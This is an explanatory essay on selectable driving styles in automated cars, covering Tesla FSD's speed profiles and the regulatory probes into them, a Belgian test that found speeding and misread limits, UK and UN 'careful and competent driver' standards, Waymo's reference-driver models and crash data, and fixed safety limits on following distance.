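Adaptive cruise control has long let drivers choose among a few following distances, and Tesla lets them choose a whole driving style. Its level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches. After releasing version 14 in October 2025, Tesla replaced the setting that let owners choose a maximum speed with five "speed profiles", from Sloth through Chill, Standard and Hurry to Mad Max. Each profile determines how fast the car goes and how often it overtakes and changes lanes, according to *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

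Tesla, which first used the name Mad Max in 2018, promised that the new version would bring "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its Hurry mode. Reports soon followed of cars speeding and rolling through stop signs, as Engadget described in *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, asked Tesla for information. Tesla did not reply to a request for comment from the Reuters journalist David Shepardson, but it reposted a description of the car weaving through traffic that ended, "If you are running late, this is the mode for you."

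NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas on 7 October, before the new Mad Max mode reached owners, over 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. These figures are therefore not evidence about Mad Max, though news stories often mention them alongside it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, mostly describes cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes, which are errors that hardly anyone would choose as a driving style.

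In December 2025, when NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies and 4 media reports, it sent Tesla a long list of questions. For each incident, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for the software version, the location and the speed at the first alert, among many other details. It does not ask which speed profile the driver had selected, so Tesla could answer every question without revealing whether the aggressive profiles cause more violations.

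Tesla got an extension to 23 February 2026 for two of the questions, partly because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand. In March, Electrek listed the investigation as still running. NHTSA had just upgraded a separate investigation into crashes in poor visibility.

Owners complain instead that the profiles are unpredictable. Some told IT之家 that Standard is too fast, while others found Mad Max driving below the limit, and a profile can change considerably with a software update. A driving style is supposed to be habitual, so a profile that changes with every update hardly counts as one.

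Combining speed and style in one setting also excludes some reasonable choices. Someone who wants to overtake briskly but never break the limit has no profile to select. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, has rejected calls to restore the maximum speed setting as an "anti-pattern" and said Tesla is trying to fit the driving to each person's preferences instead.

### Rolling through stop signs

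Many American drivers slow to walking pace at a stop sign but do not quite stop. An earlier Tesla setting copied this habit, and NHTSA stopped it. From 2020, the setting let test versions of FSD roll at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) through junctions where every road has a stop sign, provided that the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and that no road at the junction had a speed limit above 30 mph.

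The rolling-stop feature was part of a driving-style setting, and the on-screen description of the "Assertive" profile included the warning that the car "may perform rolling stops". In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

The feature had some merit, since it copied what people do and worked only at low speed when the junction seemed empty. But the safety of a rolling stop depends on the car noticing everyone nearby, and a full stop gives it another second or so to find a pedestrian it has missed. Small failure rates also add up across a fleet. If 54,000 cars each pass five such junctions a day and overlook somebody once in 100,000 times, the fleet overlooks nearly three people a day. Anna, as a single driver, might roll through stop signs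 for thirty years without this happening.

The recall established that the car had to obey traffic laws even if its owner chose an assertive profile. The reports about Mad Max, if accurate, suggest that the same habit returned three years later.

### The Belgian test of Tesla's system

In November 2026, several outlets reported that Tesla's system speeds and overtakes cyclists. Woodard (2026) joked in the headline *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* that this was progress. The reports were based on a test in which Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove about 400 kilometres with the system over three days in July.

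Landymore (2026) reports in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* that a car running FSD exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested, at an average of 44 km/h. It also repeatedly tried to overtake on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to pass bicycles, and the supervising driver had to abort the manoeuvre several times.

With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in about 13 metres. A car that starts at 44 km/h is still travelling at about 42 km/h after that distance.

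The car's speeding resembles that of drivers who ignore signs, but it probably happens because the car is using the wrong speed limit. In 90% of the 30 km/h zones, the screen showed the wrong limit, often 50 km/h, even though the car had just recognised a sign for 30. If the car is using a limit of 50, then 44 km/h is below it. Australian tests point to a similar weakness, since the University of Queensland (2026) found that the same system had trouble with limits that apply only at certain times, such as those near schools.

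The remedy for speeding depends on its cause. An engineer can remove a copied habit by changing the training or the style setting, but even the gentlest driving profile will speed if the car registers a lower limit as 50. A neural network could also learn to speed by imitating recordings of people who ignore the signs, and an outside tester who saw only the car's speed could not tell whether it had copied the habit or misread the limit.

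Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, adds that the car behaved "cautiously and courteously" around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them. The Brussels Times's *Flanders approves use of self-driving Teslas on public roads* (2026) reports that the Flemish transport minister had praised the system's "defensive driving style" when approving it. These descriptions can be right even if the car breaks the speed limit, because the scale from defensive to aggressive driving measures the gaps a car leaves and how sharply it manoeuvres.

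A campaign group's three-day test can't show how often this happens across Europe, but it was specific enough for regulators to check the results on the same streets.

### How far above the limit?

Some of the speeding by Tesla's FSD in Europe came from a setting that allowed the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD with this setting in April 2026, and Belgium and a handful of other countries followed. In September, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that European governments should reject the function. In November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, which cut the margin to 10%, as Afonso reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026).

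Where the limit is 50 km/h, the highest permitted speed thus fell from 75 to 55 km/h. The energy of a crash grows with the square of speed, so it is 125% higher at 75 km/h than at the limit, but only 21% higher at 55 km/h. However, the margin applies to whatever limit the car's software uses, even if that limit is wrong. If the software mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone, a 10% margin still allows the car to drive at 55 km/h.

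Tesla defends its cars' speeds by comparing them with other drivers' speeds. A study it released in September found that its cars match the surrounding traffic. EVwire, a trade site, reports from Tesla's data that the car drove at or below the traffic's median speed in 98% of 708 samples. This addresses the worry that the system drives faster than people do, but not the worry that it speeds, because the median driver may be speeding too. If most people drive at 40 km/h on a street with a 30 km/h limit, a car that also drives at 40 matches the traffic but breaks the limit.

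There is a case for letting an automated car match the speed of surrounding traffic, since a much slower car provokes overtaking. The case is stronger on a motorway than on a residential street, where pedestrians are most at risk from a fast car.

RDW based its approval on more than the speed setting. Over 18 months, it carried out more than 1,000 test runs and compared Tesla's data from cars using FSD with data from recent Teslas without it. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, nearly 40,000 cars then drove about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That distance is too short to show much about fatal crashes. Dutch roads see roughly five deaths per billion vehicle kilometres, so ordinary drivers would be expected to cause about a tenth of a death over 24 million kilometres. RDW now requires safety reports every month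 instead of every year.

Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, which also weakens comparisons between driving with and without it. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39*, a page of safety data, that its fleet comparison does not control for time of day or traffic difficulty. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) called Tesla's safety statistics misleading.

The next decision is whether to approve the system across the European Union. Member states may vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), which notes that Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The EU postponed the meeting from an earlier date, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). France will vote in favour, according to Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026).

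### The careful and competent driver

Cars that drive without supervision face a different legal test. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", rather than average ones. In 2025, the government planned to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027.

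The phrase "competent and careful driver" comes from existing British law, which defines the offence of careless driving as driving below the standard expected of such a driver. That standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

The standard also leaves room for variety. The Act refers to drivers in the plural and to a level of safety, and careful people differ in how they reach it. One may keep a headway of 1.8 seconds and another 2.5, and one may overtake a slow lorry at the first good opportunity while another stays behind it for ten kilometres. A court would have no reason to call any of these drivers careless. The standard does rule out the aggressive end of the range, since tailgating is a textbook example of careless driving.

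The Act requires a self-driving car to travel legally as well as safely. It defines travelling legally as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A car designed to exceed the speed limit would be unlikely to meet this requirement, however skilfully it drove.

UN Regulation 157, part of the vehicle approval rules that many countries use, defines the same driver more exactly. It covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and it includes a model of a competent and careful human driver to show which collisions the car should be able to prevent. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

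These numbers determine how large a gap the model driver needs. If the automated car is 10 metres per second faster than the car cutting in, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before braking starts, 5.5 while the braking builds up and another 3.9 before the speeds are equal. The model driver therefore avoids a crash if the gap is at least 21 metres, and the automated car must also avoid a crash in those cases.

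The same arithmetic shows what the model leaves out. For example, two automated cars approach a slow lorry at different speeds, and the lorry pulls out 30 metres ahead.

| Speed advantage over the lorry | Gap the model driver needs | Result at 30 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 21 m | No crash |
| 15 m/s | 36 m | Crash |

The faster car crashes, but the model driver, starting from the same speed, would crash too. The crash therefore counts as unpreventable under this test, although a calmer driving style would have prevented it. The test covers only how the car reacts to danger, so other rules have to cover the driving that led to it. Regulation 157, for instance, also sets a minimum following distance, which at 60 km/h is the distance covered in 1.6 seconds.

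### Waymo's reference drivers

Waymo has developed its own models of a competent human driver, called reference drivers, to judge how well its cars avoid collisions. The first, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), represents a driver who is never drunk or sleepy and always looks at the road ahead.

NIEON's reaction time varies with the situation. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* measures it from the moment events violate the driver's expectations, which Waymo calls surprise. A driver responds quickly if the car in front brakes hard without warning, but takes longer to realise that something is wrong if it slows down gradually. A fixed reaction time, like the one in the UN model, would make people look too slow in the first case and too fast in the second.

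*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Each took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake.

| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

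A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be chance, though Waymo's software also left a lower risk of serious injury than NIEON in every simulated conflict. NIEON is a demanding benchmark, since no real person is attentive all the time. But Waymo had already published the same figures in 2022, so they describe software that is several years old.

In Waymo's earlier simulations of the Chandler crashes, its software prevented more than half of the avoidable ones without any emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early for a car that was about to turn across its path. The 16 conflicts are the cases that remained. Leaving room and slowing early are matters of driving style, and in these simulations they prevented more crashes than quick reactions did.

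In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON developed with researchers at Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, while ReD also models what they believe is happening, how unsure they are, and whether they brake, swerve or do both. It uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to avoid surprise.

A simplified example shows how surprise builds up. Ben sees an oncoming car and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will cross into his lane. It then drifts towards the centre line. A car that is crossing would do that 80% of the time, and a car that is not would do it 10% of the time, so the probability of a drift was 13.5%. Ben's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, which is 2.0, and his belief that the car is crossing rises to 30%. If it drifts again, the surprise is only 1.2,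 because the probability of a drift had risen to 31%, and his belief rises to 77%. If he acts once his total surprise exceeds 3, he acts after the second drift.

ReD also includes some limits of the human body. People can see looming, the growth of an approaching object in their field of view, but they cannot measure a time to collision. The rate of looming is roughly the object's width times the closing speed, divided by the distance squared. For a car 1.8 metres wide and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that is 0.41 degrees per second at 50 metres and 1.65 at 25 metres. Halving the distance quadruples the rate, which is one reason people react late to a slow vehicle far ahead. The model also includes the time a driver takes to move a foot from the accelerator to the brake. If that takes 0.2 seconds, a car at 108 km/h travels another 6 metres.

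The research behind ReD, published in *Nature Communications*, tested the model in two situations: a car ahead that brakes and an oncoming car that enters the driver's lane. The model reproduced average results from earlier research on how people avoid collisions, as well as the timing and choice of manoeuvres in a recent driving-simulator study. This is good evidence that the model describes how people react, but it doesn't show whether those people were careful and competent. The model would also need separate tests for merges, cyclists and crowded junctions.

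Waymo says that ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict, so it could in principle cover the habits that the UN model takes as given. But a single reference driver has only one level of caution. If ReD slows to 40 km/h beside a row of parked cars, driving at 43 is not necessarily careless, because many careful people might do the same. To find out how much variety is acceptable, researchers would need to know the range of speeds that a population of careful drivers chooses.

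Waymo also designs the benchmark it uses to grade its own cars. It has released the research code so that others can examine it, though the licence does not allow commercial use. It is also working with regulators and standards bodies on agreed reference models.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's crash record suggests that a car can be much safer than human drivers without offering passengers a choice of styles. *From the road* (Waymo, 2026) compares more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March 2026, with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, regardless of who was at fault. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 84% fewer involving cyclists. An update reported by Fortune in November, covering more than 270 million miles up to the end of June, also showed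 82% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo estimates that its cars have had 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have. Together with the 94% reduction, this implies about 3 such crashes instead of about 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 82% to 99% from chance alone, though even 82% would be large.

Waymo did this analysis itself. In the company's announcement, Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said that it had paid close attention to making the comparison fair. The separate study by Teoh and colleagues, which defined a crash differently, found a smaller reduction of 68% in crashes overall.

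None of this shows that offering a choice of styles would make Waymo's cars less safe, because the company has never publicly tested a choice of styles against a single one. Its cars also never get tired and can see in every direction at once, which probably matters more than their following distance. Even the single style became more assertive during 2025. Waymo's record does refute one argument for variety, that a car must reproduce the range of human habits to be safe among people.

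### Choice within fixed limits

The obvious compromise is to fix the safety limits for everyone and let each person choose freely inside them. For following distance, an engineer can calculate the limit. Two cars travel at speed v, and the one in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind reacts after t seconds. To stop in time, it needs a headway of at least

minimum headway = t + (v/2) × (1/own braking − 1/braking of the car in front)

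At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), an automated car might react in 0.3 seconds and brake at 6 metres per second squared, while the car in front brakes at 8. The minimum safe following gap is then 0.3 + 15 × (1/6 − 1/8), or about 0.93 seconds. Anna, who takes one second to react, would need 1.63 seconds in the same car.

Her usual headway of one second is therefore dangerous when she drives but within the limit when the software does. On a wet road, where the two cars might brake at only 4 and 5 metres per second squared, the software's minimum rises to 1.05 seconds, so it would have to overrule her setting. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the Israeli company Mobileye published a stricter version of this calculation, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which assumes that the car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts.

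The formula covers only the danger of hitting the car in front. The driver of that car sees an unfamiliar car one second behind and cannot know how quickly it will react. A minimum gap that was also set with other people in mind would be longer, and the UN's minimum of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h is far longer than the formula requires.

Other habits divide in a similar way into a part that is a matter of taste and a part that is not.

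| Habit | What a person could choose | What should stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Following | Any headway above the minimum | The minimum for the speed and the road surface |
| Speed | How far below the limit to drive | The limit itself |
| Overtaking | How long to put up with a slow lorry | The gap left for the driver behind |
| Stop signs | How briskly to pull away | The full stop |
| Cyclists | How long to wait before passing | The passing distance, and any ban on passing |

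The choices in the middle column mostly affect the people in the car. Most passengers would lose little if the car didn't copy the rest, since even aggressive drivers tend to prefer being driven defensively.

An automated car should sometimes be allowed to break a traffic rule. For example, it is sensible to cross a double yellow line to pass a delivery truck, as Waymo's cars do. But that exception depends on the situation and is the same for every passenger, so a car should not be more likely to make it because its passenger is in a hurry.

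The car also must not relax these limits to save time. *Drive My Way* does not meet this requirement, because an aggressive instruction lowers the minimum time to collision that the car treats as safe.

Even a car that stays within every limit may crash more often in its most aggressive profile, because it spends more time close to those limits. A fleet-wide average can hide this. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles, while an automated car has 1 in its standard profile and 5 in its aggressive one. If owners use the aggressive profile for a tenth of their miles, the fleet averages 1.4 crashes per million miles and appears safer than human drivers, even though the aggressive profile crashes two and a half times as often as they do. Regulators should therefore ask for separate crash rates for each profile.

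South Korean testers had a chance to make that comparison in December 2025, when they tried Tesla's profiles from Sloth to Mad Max. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD earns high praise in South Korea's real-world autonomous driving test* mentions speed-limit and bus-lane violations, but a summary of the article does not link them to particular profiles.

### Who answers for an aggressive setting?

If Anna selects Mad Max and the car speeds, Anna pays the fine. Regulators in the US and Europe agree that the driver of a level 2 car remains responsible for everything. NHTSA said so when it asked about Mad Max. RDW calls FSD a "driver controlled assistance system", and a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry said the driver "remains 100% responsible".

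The principle assumes that Anna can control the car's speed and knows the limit. Tesla owners can no longer set a maximum speed, so those who dislike the car's choice have to change profile or take over. Some told IT之家 that they often do. In the Belgian test, the screen showed a limit of 50 when it was 30. The European Cyclists' Federation, which Landymore quotes, places such systems in "an uneasy middle ground of driver and vehicle responsibility".

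The driver also needs time to react. NHTSA accepts that the driver is responsible, but it is investigating whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that nobody could intervene. A driver has plenty of time to brake when the car is speeding on an open road, but may not have time to react to a sudden lane change in dense traffic, and an aggressive profile produces more lane changes.

Britain's Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised self-driving car drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is in control, though they keep other duties, such as having insurance. If the car had an aggressive mode that broke the speed limit, the company would have to answer for the speeding, so it would have good reason not to offer one.

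It seems better to hold the company responsible for style settings, because the company decides what each profile does and can change it overnight. If the law keeps the driver responsible, as it does for level 2, the driver should at least have a speed setting that the car never exceeds.

When a driverless taxi speeds, there is no driver to blame. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed through active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents, three of them from videos on social media, and no crashes in an estimated fleet of 1,000 cars. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The cars may have misread the signs or learned from people who ignore them, but either way the passengers did not choose the speed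 and had no pedal to correct it.
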